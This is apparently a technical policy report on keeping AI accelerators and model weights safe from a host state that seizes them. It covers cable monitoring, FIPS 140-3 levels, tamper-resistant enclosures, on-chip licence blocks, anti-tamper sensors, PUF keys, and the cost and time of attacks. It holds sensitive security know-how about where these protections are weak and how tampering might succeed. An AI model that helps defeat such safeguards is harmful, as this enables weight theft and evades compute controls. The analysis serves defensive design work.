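Status signals depend on a chip that both sides trust to report honestly. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that rival states should not expect to have such a chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip so well that even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that they can detect tampering by a highly capable attacker unless people or sensors watch the hardware.

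The proposal therefore monitors the cables around groups of ordinary accelerators. It works in four steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves each group. They send the other parties only hashes of it.
2. The host stores the traffic itself.
3. The other parties later pick some of the hashes at random, and the host must bring the matching traffic to an isolated room inside the data centre.
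4. Computers supplied by the host, the other parties and a third party each repeat the declared computation there. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

The companion paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) places taps on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world.

The only computers each side has to trust are its own. The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to examine, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can check under a microscope. The system also relies heavily on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, the tap cabling and the outer perimeter. Inspectors check the optical parts and any seals by random sampling. Cankaya wants the system to be ready within weeks or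 months and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

The case rests on an explicit assumption that the host wants to avoid being caught. Such a host is deterred if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

A 95% chance of detection can deter cheating even if the loss from being caught is only slightly more than the gain. At 0.3%, the chance for the single altered accelerator, the loss would have to be more than 333 times the gain. Random checks of the traffic can reach a 95% chance of detecting large-scale cheating, because computers can examine thousands of records without anyone opening a machine.

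This argument is strong when the adversary is covert, because the proposal relies on guarding and inspection, which states already know how to do, rather than on solving an open problem in chip security. But nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft, and the explainer *If you can't trust then verify* repeats Cankaya's caution that many pieces still need extensive work. A state could also rehearse its attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment. Cankaya replies that the state would still have to defeat every layer at once on each attempt.

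If the host expels the guards and inspectors, as North Korea did, the partners learn of it immediately and know that a faulty part isn't to blame. But nothing in the proposal stops the accelerators from working. They are ordinary machines with monitors attached to their cables, so once the guards have gone, the host can disconnect the taps and run whatever it likes, including any weights in the building that it can read. The partners lose the 21 days of protection in the earlier example and have only the 30 days of use time for a response that takes 60.

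The partners' records would not help much either. They hold only hashes of the traffic, while the host holds the traffic itself, because the design does not let confidential data leave the building, even encrypted. If the partners had begun to suspect cheating a month before the expulsion, they could not make the host produce the evidence afterward.

The loss of access can also last a long time. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel had bombed 17 months earlier, in June 2025. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Partners who answered a seizure with force might therefore lose the chance to find out what the holder had done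 with the machines.

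## Making tampering slow and expensive

Once a holder has expelled the inspectors, the partners depend on how long the machines can withstand an attack. The timing test used an invented defeat time of 21 days, but a real specification needs a figure backed by evidence. Buyers of secure hardware usually look first at its certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys.

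### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

NIST, the US standards agency, defines four levels of increasing security. Government-licensed laboratories test each product in eleven areas, including software, self-tests and physical security. The table lists the requirements that matter most for seized hardware, based on outlines by three vendors: SecureW2 (*FIPS 140-3 Explained*), DataLocker, and Utimaco (*FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*).

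| Level | Physical protection | Who may operate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts, nothing more | No complex access controls |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings | Anyone with the right role |
| 3 | A strong case that erases secrets if someone opens a cover | Named individuals |
| 4 | A barrier on all sides that detects intrusion and erases secrets, plus protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages | Named individuals with more than one proof of identity |

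Level 4 is far above Level 3. According to Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of *Security Engineering*, IBM engineers proposed six levels, and the government adopted the first three and made the sixth its Level 4. Many of the better commercial products fell between Levels 3 and 4 and were informally called Level 3.5. Under earlier versions of the standard, experts could often attack Level 3 devices easily. NIST proposed five levels in 2007 but returned to four in *FIPS 140-3, Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009). For hardware that a holder can work on undisturbed, only Level 4 is a sensible starting point.

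Even a Level 4 certificate is weak evidence that a product would resist a state with a laboratory and months to work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard was not written with such attackers explicitly in scope. A certificate records that a product met the requirements, but it does not estimate the defeat time or how much money an attacker would need.

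Certificates also apply only to the hardware and firmware versions they list, and they don't cover some attacks. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for IBM's 4770 security module, marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. That category is for attacks the standard has no specific tests for, so the certificate doesn't cover the module's resistance to them.

An older IBM module, the 4758, was the first commercial product to reach Level 4, the top level. Anderson and a group of students put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way to defeat its hardware. However, Anderson and Mike Bond found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, and an attacker could use these to extract the module's keys without breaking its physical protection.

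Anderson wrote that the best modules used in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack. Petrie and Aarne think states can likely defeat them, which is compatible with Anderson's claim because a state may have unpublished methods. Outsiders cannot easily check, because IBM and Private Machines, the two companies whose Level 4 devices Petrie and Aarne discuss, publish little about how their tamper protection works. A buyer who needs to know how long a device would hold out would have to commission a private attack on it, with a stated budget and deadline.

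### Which devices hold the top level

Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025. That count is out of date because certificates expire. According to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, became historical on 21 September 2026. sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* and NIST's certificate for the 4770 both give that expiry date. The certificate for an older IBM module, NIST's *Certificate #3164*, had already expired.

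| Device | Form | Level 4 status |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4767 | Plug-in card | FIPS 140-2, expired earlier |
| IBM 4769 and 4770 | Plug-in cards | FIPS 140-2, expired September 2026 |
| Private Machines ENFORCER | Whole server | FIPS 140-2, now historical |
| Private Machines ENFORCER R2 | Successor to the above | FIPS 140-3 review pending in September 2025; level not stated |
| Utimaco CSe-Series | Network appliance or plug-in card | FIPS 140-3 validation in progress when last reported |

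The devices did not become weaker when their certificates expired in September, but a supplier who now advertises Level 4 should be able to give the number of a current FIPS 140-3 certificate, which the buyer can look up in NIST's public list. Utimaco's Se-Series, for example, has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, but only at Level 3. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, which tracks products awaiting validation, lists the ENFORCER R2 as under review but does not give the outcome.

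The ENFORCER is the most relevant of these devices for AI because it protects a whole computer. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a partner page, describes it as the first server certified to Level 4. Its enclosure immediately erases the module's secrets if someone tampers with it, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*. Designers can therefore protect something as large as a server, but enclosing a server full of accelerators is much harder.

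### Heat, cables and repairs

IBM's modules plug into an ordinary PCIe slot, which supplies at most 75 watts. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. Four of them produce up to 4.8 kilowatts, and the 72 in an NVL72 rack produce up to about 86 kilowatts, not counting other components. All of this heat has to pass through a barrier that is meant to let nothing else out.

Petrie and Aarne describe two places to put the barrier. One is between the chip and its cooler, where it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. The other is around both, with openings for the coolant. An air-cooled enclosure could draw air through metallised foam that blocks direct line of sight to the inside. A liquid-cooled one could keep its own coolant in a sealed loop and pass the heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no liquid crosses the boundary.

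The volume of data is the next difficulty. A security module mostly handles short requests, such as signing a message, while an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators. If those links leave the enclosure, the chips have to encrypt everything on them, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. That is acceptable, but the encryption also has to keep up without slowing the chips' communication. Putting the whole group of accelerators inside one enclosure removes the need to encrypt these links, but the enclosure has to be larger.

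The need for repairs favours smaller enclosures. For security, nobody should open an enclosure after its makers have sealed it, but accelerators fail. Suppose that 5% of them fail each year. An enclosure with one accelerator then has a 5% chance of a failure within the year, one with four has a 19% chance, and a sealed rack of 72 has a 98% chance. The rack would lose about 13 accelerators over four years. Its designers could include spares, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in the NVL72, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

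### Chip, server, rack or building

The holder also gains more by defeating a larger enclosure. The table uses four accelerators per server and 72 per rack, and assumes that one building contains all 10,000.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Enclosures to defeat for 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Protection can begin early in the supply chain | Heat must cross the barrier, and all outgoing data needs encryption | 10,000 |
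| Server | Fits standard server dimensions | Pipes and fast cables cross the barrier | 2,500 |
| Rack | The fastest links stay inside | Frequent failures and 86 kilowatts of heat | 139 |
| Building | Ordinary machines and cooling | Staff must come and go | 1 |

If defeating one enclosure costs $50,000, tampering costs the holder $50,000 per accelerator when each has its own enclosure, but only about $700 when 72 share one rack enclosure. A larger enclosure also has more surface where a flaw could occur. However, large enclosures are faster to develop because they do not have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. Petrie and Aarne value this speed because they want protection ready by 2027 for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade.

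A building is the easiest boundary to provide, but it works worst in the three-party example because the troops are already inside. Walls, guards and locked doors may delay them for an hour, but after that the same defenses protect the host's engineers from interruption. A chip-sized boundary is the hardest to design, but it makes the holder do the most work per accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining a chip-sized enclosure with a larger one, which would make it harder for an attacker to get tools close to the chip.

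If the partners mainly fear that the weights will be stolen, they should keep the decryption key in as few devices as possible and spend more on protecting each device.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A determined holder may eventually get through any enclosure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, proposes adding a further obstacle inside each accelerator chip by scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks across it. Each block would independently check that the chip has permission to run, and would control a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits right next to them.

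Permission works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number that it has almost certainly never used before.
2. The chip's owner passes this number to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

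The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. In the three-party example, the partners would stop signing licences. The host could use up the remaining allowance, but would lose it if it switched the machines off to move them. No off signal has to reach the chip, so the host gains nothing by cutting the network.

The partners would have to choose the size of the allowance carefully. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, so that an ordinary network failure does not stop legitimate work. After a seizure, the host could also use the chips for those days. Because the allowance counts operations, a chip left powered but idle would keep its remaining allowance.

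The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the overhead of 10,000 blocks is

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

This counts only the blocks. The chip would also need circuits to collect the random numbers and deliver the licences, and engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks into a crowded layout. Petrie expects each round of licences to require about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, although 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes. This outgoing data may worry the operators of data centres that allow no outside connections.

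Petrie's blocks are meant mainly to defend against a secret project with a billion-dollar budget that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. They are much less useful against theft of the weights, because they stop the chip from computing but do not hide what is already in its memory. They also cannot protect existing accelerators, because manufacturers would have to build them into a new generation. The paper presents a design and an analysis of possible attacks, but no test chip.

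### When the lock cannot be changed

In the main design, the manufacturer builds the authoriser's public key and the signature-checking method permanently into the circuit. An attacker cannot replace the key, and the chip contains no secret worth extracting. But nobody can repair the chip if the signature method turns out to be weak. Anyone who learned to forge a signature could then issue licences for every chip that relied on the method without touching any of them, and having ten thousand identical blocks instead of one would not prevent this.

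Such a weakness can appear suddenly, as it did in the signature scheme Rainbow. Its designers submitted it in 2017 to NIST's search for signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it reached the final round. In February 2022, after more than four years of public review, Ward Beullens described an attack in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that recovered a secret key for the scheme's lowest security level in about two days. NIST left Rainbow out of the schemes it selected that July.

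NIST could choose other schemes, but a manufacturer that had built Rainbow into a million accelerators could not have replaced it. The attack does not show a similar flaw in the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), the widely used method that Petrie suggests. ECDSA has had far more scrutiny, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break it.

Petrie's remedy is to mix several kinds of block on each chip. Some could use quantum-resistant signatures, others could use secret keys shared with the authoriser, and a few could store a long list of secret bits and use no cryptography. If a chip had 10,000 blocks divided equally among four designs, an attacker who broke one signature method would still face 7,500 working blocks. One drawback is that blocks with shared keys put secrets back on the chip. Petrie would give each block its own secret, so that extracting one would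 not unlock the others.

The authoriser's private key needs equal care. Anyone who stole it could sign valid licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. The three partners would want to require joint signing anyway.

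### What an attack costs

An attack on many devices has two kinds of cost. The holder pays once to work out how to defeat the protection, then pays again for each device:

total cost = research + number of chips × cost per chip

Suppose research costs $50 million and the host wants to unlock 10,000 accelerators. The table compares two possible costs per chip with buying new accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each.

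| | Unlock at $5,000 each | Unlock at $50,000 each | Buy new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $50 million | $50 million | None |
| Cost for 10,000 chips | $50 million | $500 million | $300 million |
| Total | $100 million | $550 million | $300 million |
| Average per chip | $10,000 | $55,000 | $30,000 |

If unlocking costs $5,000 per chip, the host saves $200 million by attacking the seized accelerators instead of buying new ones. With these figures, the two options cost the same at $25,000 per chip. At $50,000, the host would do better to buy new accelerators, if it can find a seller. If sanctions raised the price of new accelerators to $60,000, even the $50,000 attack would be slightly cheaper than buying. The protection may therefore need to be strongest against the states that find it hardest to buy accelerators.

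Failed attempts further raise the cost per working chip. If the attack ruins half of the chips, the host spends the same $100 million for 5,000 working accelerators, or $20,000 each. With a firmware flaw, the host might instead unlock all the chips remotely for little more than the cost of the research, an average of $5,000 each. Money spent on better enclosures would be wasted if the firmware remained the cheaper route.

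The host needs to break into only one chip to steal the weights, so it pays about $50 million whichever cost per chip applies. Gekker and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so theft could still be cheaper than training. The next theft from the same type of device would cost even less because the host has already done the research. Partners who want to protect weights must therefore make the first success expensive, while those who want to deny the host computing capacity can concentrate on making every later chip as hard to break into as the first.

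The partners can set a target for the cost of tampering by working backwards from the host's budget. A host with $1 billion that spends $50 million on research has $95,000 left for each of 10,000 chips. To prevent the host from unlocking them all, the partners would have to make each chip cost more than $95,000 to unlock. They also have to pay for the protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest as a rough guide that owners might accept an extra 1–2% on the cost of their hardware in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. On a $30,000 accelerator, that is between $300 and $6,000.

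None of these costs is well known, even for the best existing enclosures. Equipment may not be the main expense, since skilled people are scarcer. Anderson reports that attackers can rent instruments that only well-funded laboratories once owned, in one case for about $100 an hour.

### What an attack takes in time

Scarce specialists also limit the speed of the attack. If the host has 20 workbenches and each chip takes two days to unlock, it can unlock ten chips a day. At that rate, 10,000 chips take 1,000 days, or nearly three years. By then the chips will have lost much of their value for frontier work.

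However, the host could use the accelerators as it unlocks them. It would have 20 after two days, which may be enough to run a finished model, and 600 after 60 days, when the partners' response takes effect in the earlier example. Unlocking 2,048, the number DeepSeek used to train V3, would take 205 days. To unlock all 10,000 within 60 days, the host would need 334 benches and enough specialists to staff them.

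These times start when the research is finished, which may be before the seizure if the host has rehearsed. The partners should set the required defeat time as the time needed to defeat the protections on enough chips to make the host dangerous.

### Three designs from 2026

Attackers with physical access have already defeated TEE-based protection (sold as "confidential computing") in some servers. Three proposals from 2026 aim for stronger protection, and each assumes a different amount of control over the building.

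Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a device that would store a model's weights and do all the model's computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. Unlike a TEE, it would have no operating system or other general-purpose software. It would accept inputs, run the model and return outputs, and its circuits would include no command for reading the weights. The weights would sit in an area of memory that the owner could write to only once. A separate area would hold inputs and results, and only fixed pathways would connect the two. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations.

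Such a simple device would be easier to check than an ordinary accelerator, and perhaps its main security properties could even be proved mathematically. It would still be much harder to build than a hardware security module, because the enclosure would have to contain effectively a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production.

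In the three-party example, the secure weight module could let the host use the model without giving it access to the weights. The host could not then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, but it could keep sending questions unless the module also required a current licence. With enough answers, the host might train a second model to imitate the first. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an open problem, and suggest limiting the detail in each answer and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

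The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, covers the whole site. It is meant to let AI companies protect their models by 2028 or 2029 against the most capable states. The assumed attack involves the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The standard places machines that handle the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", with shielded racks and encrypted links between accelerators. It also limits how fast data can physically leave an enclave. At one megabit a second, for example, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave.

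The standard also relies on people. At least two cleared staff must be present in the protected areas, visitors need an escort, and guards must answer some alarms within five minutes. These rules would make a secret theft very difficult, but after a seizure the host would choose the staff and the guards. The host could also carry storage devices out of the building, so the limit on outgoing data would no longer delay it. The encryption and the tamper protection on the accelerators would remain, but the draft standard leaves the choice of tamper protection to each organisation. It also lists as open questions whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings.

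RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models at the same level of security. Each site's system would be divided into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. Because the software would be fixed and outside connections limited, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

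RAND considers such centres buildable today with proven technologies, while Gekker and colleagues expect a secure weight module to take several years. The estimates differ partly because a data centre can restrict who reaches its machines, whereas the module is meant to protect the weights even when an attacker has the module. RAND's design could make sense for the partners while they trust the host to guard the site. To protect the machines from the host itself, they would still need accelerators that can withstand tampering by the host's engineers.

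## Setting off a response: sensors, orders and false alarms

A host with enough specialists and time will probably get through any enclosure, so the partners want the machines to erase their keys or stop working before that happens. A sensor inside the device can start this response when it detects an intrusion. The partners can also send an order from outside, or the device can respond when a permission they must keep renewing expires. The host can interfere with all of these by cutting the network and the power.

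| Trigger | Network cut | Network and power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in the device | Works | Works until the device's own battery runs down |
| Order from outside | Never arrives | Never arrives |
| Lapse of a permission | Works when the permission runs out | The device cannot compute, and needs a valid permission when power returns |

An order is therefore useful mainly before the seizure is complete. If the partners see troops approaching the building, they may have an hour in which the network still works.

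The operating licences described earlier expire on their own, even if the host isolates the chip. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing. The chip needs a clock or usage counter that the host cannot reset, and if it loses track of time during a power cut, it should treat its licence as expired. But even a seven-day licence offers no protection against an engineer who opens the case on the first day, because only a sensor can react to the opening.

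### Meshes and simple sensors

The usual sensor in a hardware security module is a mesh of fine conductive tracks around the electronics. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if a drill cuts a track or connects two of them. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe the mesh around IBM's 4765 module in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. The mesh has four layers and is covered in hard, opaque resin. Tracks on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 mm apart. The track layout also differs from one module to the next, so an attacker who studies one learns less about the others.

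Small disturbances are harder to detect. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, calculate that losing a 5 mm square from a 100 mm square mesh would change its resistance by about 0.25%. Copper's resistance changes by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so one degree of warming would affect a copper mesh's resistance more than the intrusion would. The circuit therefore has to correct for temperature. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes the general dilemma that an enclosure has to react to slight damage but tolerate ordinary changes in its surroundings.

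A circuit can also measure the mesh's capacitance, which is the charge that neighbouring tracks hold at a given voltage. Capacitance depends on the spacing of the tracks and the material between them, so measuring it can reveal damage even after someone has reconnected a broken track. However, the circuit needed to measure capacitance is more complicated.

Simpler sensors cover other kinds of interference. Light inside a closed case suggests that someone has opened it. Temperature and voltage sensors detect attempts to push the electronics outside their normal operating range, where they may make mistakes. Immler and colleagues found that the only apparent difference between the Level 3 and Level 4 versions of an HP module was that the Level 4 version also erased its secrets when the temperature left a set range. Such limits can be tight. IBM specified its 4765 for use between 10 and 35 °C,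 which would be difficult to maintain around a rack that gives off 86 kilowatts.

Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation and lasers. They suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling a single part.

### Measuring the inside of a case by radio

A mesh has to cover the whole surface, which is difficult for something as large as a server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that instead uses antennas inside a metal case. One antenna sends a signal, and another records it after it has bounced around the interior. The system compares each recording with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. A foreign object changes the reflections, and a large enough change raises the alarm. A few antennas can cover a large, irregular space. After a legitimate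 repair, the owner can close the case and take a new reference.

In tests of the system, a robot lowered metal needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. Detection was harder in a working server because its fans and changing temperatures also affected the reflections. There the team repeatedly inserted needles 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm over ten days, while the processors alternated between idling and full load.

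The team tested a metal needle at 117 positions in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. With the alarm threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of them. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. This is impressive for a whole server, but an attacker may need only one position that the system misses. The team tested only metal needles.

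Speed is another weakness. A reading took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips. The prototype averaged ten readings at a time, so a decision based entirely on new readings would take between 2.5 and 7 seconds. Staat and colleagues had not optimised for speed and expected further engineering to shorten the readings.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) list further problems: attackers may manipulate the signal, noise makes detection less reliable, and regulators restrict such a wide band of frequencies. They added a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, so the system no longer depends on a single fixed pattern of reflections. In their experiments, the panel improved security, sensitivity and robustness.

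Radio sensing could also make air cooling safer by checking that nobody has altered the shape of the metallised foam that Petrie and Aarne suggest for the air openings.

### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann propose rotating a cheap, coarse mesh around a stationary computer. An attacker would have to work on the mesh while it was moving or stop it first. To detect braking, a sensor on the mesh measures the outward acceleration

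a = ω² × r

where ω is the speed of rotation and r the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions a minute and 10 cm from the axis, this is more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity. Slowing the mesh to half that speed would cut the reading to a quarter, which even an inexpensive sensor would detect. Nobody could survive turning with the mesh at full speed for long, so an attacker would need a remote-controlled tool that could follow its rotation.

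The design also makes cooling easier. The mesh only has to sweep past each point once per turn, so it can have gaps that let air through. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a conventional enclosure sealed in resin limits a processor to about 30 watts, compared with a theoretical 600 watts for an ordinary cooler in open air. A B200 accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, so it would still need better cooling than that.

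Their prototype had room for one or two Raspberry Pi computers, each about the size of a credit card. It exceeded 1,000 revolutions a minute, and the braking sensor's readings closely matched the theory. But they did not test it against an attack, so the claim that a spinning mesh is hard to defeat rests on mechanical reasoning. They also left protecting the shaft, where the mesh moves most slowly, to a later version.

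None of these prototypes enclosed an AI accelerator, but a company called TamperSec is developing enclosures that would. In a job advertisement, TamperSec claimed that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips and stops attackers from stealing weights or disabling on-chip governance mechanisms. A buyer should ask for the kind of figures that Staat and colleagues published, including what the testers inserted, how often the system missed it and how the enclosure behaved under full computing load.

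### Keys that disappear with the enclosure

An enclosure can also protect a key without a sensor that is always on. A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing irregularities that nobody can reproduce exactly. Immler and colleagues built one into a cover for a circuit board:

1. At the factory, a circuit measures small differences in capacitance across the cover's mesh and derives a key from them.
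2. The device encrypts its secrets with this key and then discards it, keeping only some data for correcting measurement errors.
3. At every start, the circuit checks the mesh for broken or touching tracks, measures it again and recreates the key.
4. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements differ and produce the wrong key, so the secrets stay encrypted.

The key does not exist while the device is off, so the device needs no battery to guard it. The team measured 115 covers to check that they differed enough from one another, and tested three of them between −20 and 60 °C. The team also drilled holes in several covers and, in some cases, repaired the damage.

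Each cover gives 128 readings, and the team estimated that an attacker would have to guess at least 3.46 bits for every reading that the damage changed. The table shows how many guesses it would take to recover the key, based on this figure.

| Damage | Readings changed | Bits to guess | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole | At least 23 | 80 | About 10²⁴ |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | 62 | About 5 × 10¹⁸ |
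| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | 28 | A few hundred million |

A computer could quickly try a few hundred million combinations, so the key alone would not protect the device in the last case. A second type of capacitance measurement still clearly showed the damage each time and would have raised the alarm. The attacker would also need to obtain all the unchanged readings, and Immler and colleagues did not know how anyone could do that through such a small hole. They concluded that the cover needed materials that are harder to repair. They aimed for security comparable to Level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard, well short of what the partners need.

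Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving a PUF key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds. Immler's team measured the cover in 38 milliseconds, or 384 with the extra averaging used at start-up. Even a fast PUF doesn't protect secrets once the running device has decrypted them into memory, because damaging the mesh does not remove them. Immler and colleagues therefore kept checking the mesh during operation. A seized accelerator may well be running with the weights loaded, so it would need active sensors as well as a PUF.

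A PUF could also stop an accelerator from working if the key unlocked something essential, such as its firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could use it to revive every device.

### Backup power

The choice between batteries and a PUF depends largely on what happens while the device is off.

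| | Battery-backed sensors | Enclosure PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion while the device is off | Immediate response | Detected at the next start |
| Intrusion while it is running | Response possible in milliseconds | Needs active sensors too |
| Flat battery | Secrets lost, even without an attack | No effect |
| Transport | Sensors must stay on throughout | Can travel without power |

If the sensors stay on during transport, heat and vibration can set off the alarm. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically send battery-backed modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. This is practical for plug-in cards but would be awkward for thousands of racks.

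The size of the battery depends on the sensor. A conventional mesh uses so little power that a battery can last for years. Götte and Scheuermann assume that a rotating mesh would need about 10 watts, so a large laptop battery storing 100 watt-hours would run it for 10 hours. Running it for two days in transit would take about five such batteries.

A hardware security module is always powered and destroys its contents if it loses power, as Götte and Scheuermann explain. This works well after a seizure, because the host cannot wait for the battery to run down and then open the module. Staat and colleagues say that even a brief loss of power to the monitoring system must count as tampering, since someone could have altered the system while it was off. But an ordinary power failure that outlasted the batteries would erase the keys of every device in the building.

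Self-disabling is harder to arrange than erasing memory, because some kinds of memory lose their contents when the power goes, but breaking a circuit takes energy. A device that has to damage its own chip must therefore act before its battery is empty, so an honest owner who neglected the battery could lose the accelerator. Even the batteryless cover needs some stored energy to finish erasing its secrets if someone cuts the power while it is running.

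### What false alarms cost

A device that reacts within a second leaves no time for anyone to check whether the alarm is real. The average annual loss is

number of enclosures × false alarms per enclosure per year × accelerators per enclosure

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators in separate enclosures, and each enclosure has an average of one false alarm in 1,000 years. The site then loses an average of 100 accelerators a year. If each enclosure instead holds a rack of 72 accelerators and has the same false alarm rate, the site has about 1,389 enclosures and 1.4 false alarms a year. It still loses an average of 100 accelerators a year, but loses them 72 at a time. About one year in four would have no false alarms, while about one in six would have at least three, losing 216 accelerators or more.

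| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Average accelerators lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator per enclosure, one false alarm in 1,000 years each | 100 | 100 |
| 72 per rack, one false alarm in 1,000 years per rack | 1.4 | 100 |
| 72 per rack, with 72 sensors that each have one false alarm in 1,000 years | 100 | 7,200 |
| Whole site reacts together, once in 1,000 years | 0.001 | 100 |

Losing 100 accelerators a year to false alarms is affordable. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 million, or 0.1% of the price of all 100,000, and the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier would disable 5,000 anyway. A 54-day training run on 16,000 accelerators would have two or three false alarms, while Meta recorded 466 interruptions on a run of that size. False alarms would cost less if the response only erased keys and the partners could load new ones.

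The third row shows why it may be optimistic to assume that a rack has the same false-alarm rate as a single chip. If any of 72 independent sensors can trigger the response for the whole rack, the site loses 7,200 accelerators a year. Petrie and Aarne's network of independent sensors would therefore need either very reliable sensors or a rule that more than one sensor must detect tampering before the response is triggered.

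Suppose that each of three sensors detects 95% of intrusions, independently of the others. Then 99.99% of intrusions would set off at least one sensor, and 99.3% would set off at least two. Requiring two sensors to agree would therefore miss only slightly more intrusions, while preventing nearly all false alarms caused by a fault in a single sensor. However, an attacker would then have to defeat only two sensors instead of three, and a disturbance that affected all of them could still cause a false alarm.

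The last row is the most worrying because a cooling failure, an earthquake or a faulty firmware update could set off every device at once. The average loss over many years would be the same, but the owner would lose the entire data centre in one day. Designers have to test for these shared causes separately, because they can infer little about them from a low false-alarm rate in individual devices. Some of these causes are less serious than they seem. Götte and Scheuermann note that even the 2011 Tohoku earthquake shook the ground at only about 0.3 g, while their braking sensor measures 100 g in normal operation.

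To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one false alarm in 1,000 device-years, engineers also need about 3,000 device-years of testing without a false alarm, such as 3,000 devices running for a year. Staat and colleagues ran one server for ten days, and they chose the threshold so that none of its normal readings would count as tampering. Their experiment shows how well the system detects needles, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the system would destroy keys by mistake.

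Some alarms can be predicted. Götte and Scheuermann suggest that a module with a worn bearing or a weakening battery could move its secrets to a spare module and delete its own copy before the alarm went off. For seized hardware, the partners would have to ensure that the host could not trigger such a transfer to a device it had already compromised.

### Who may give the order

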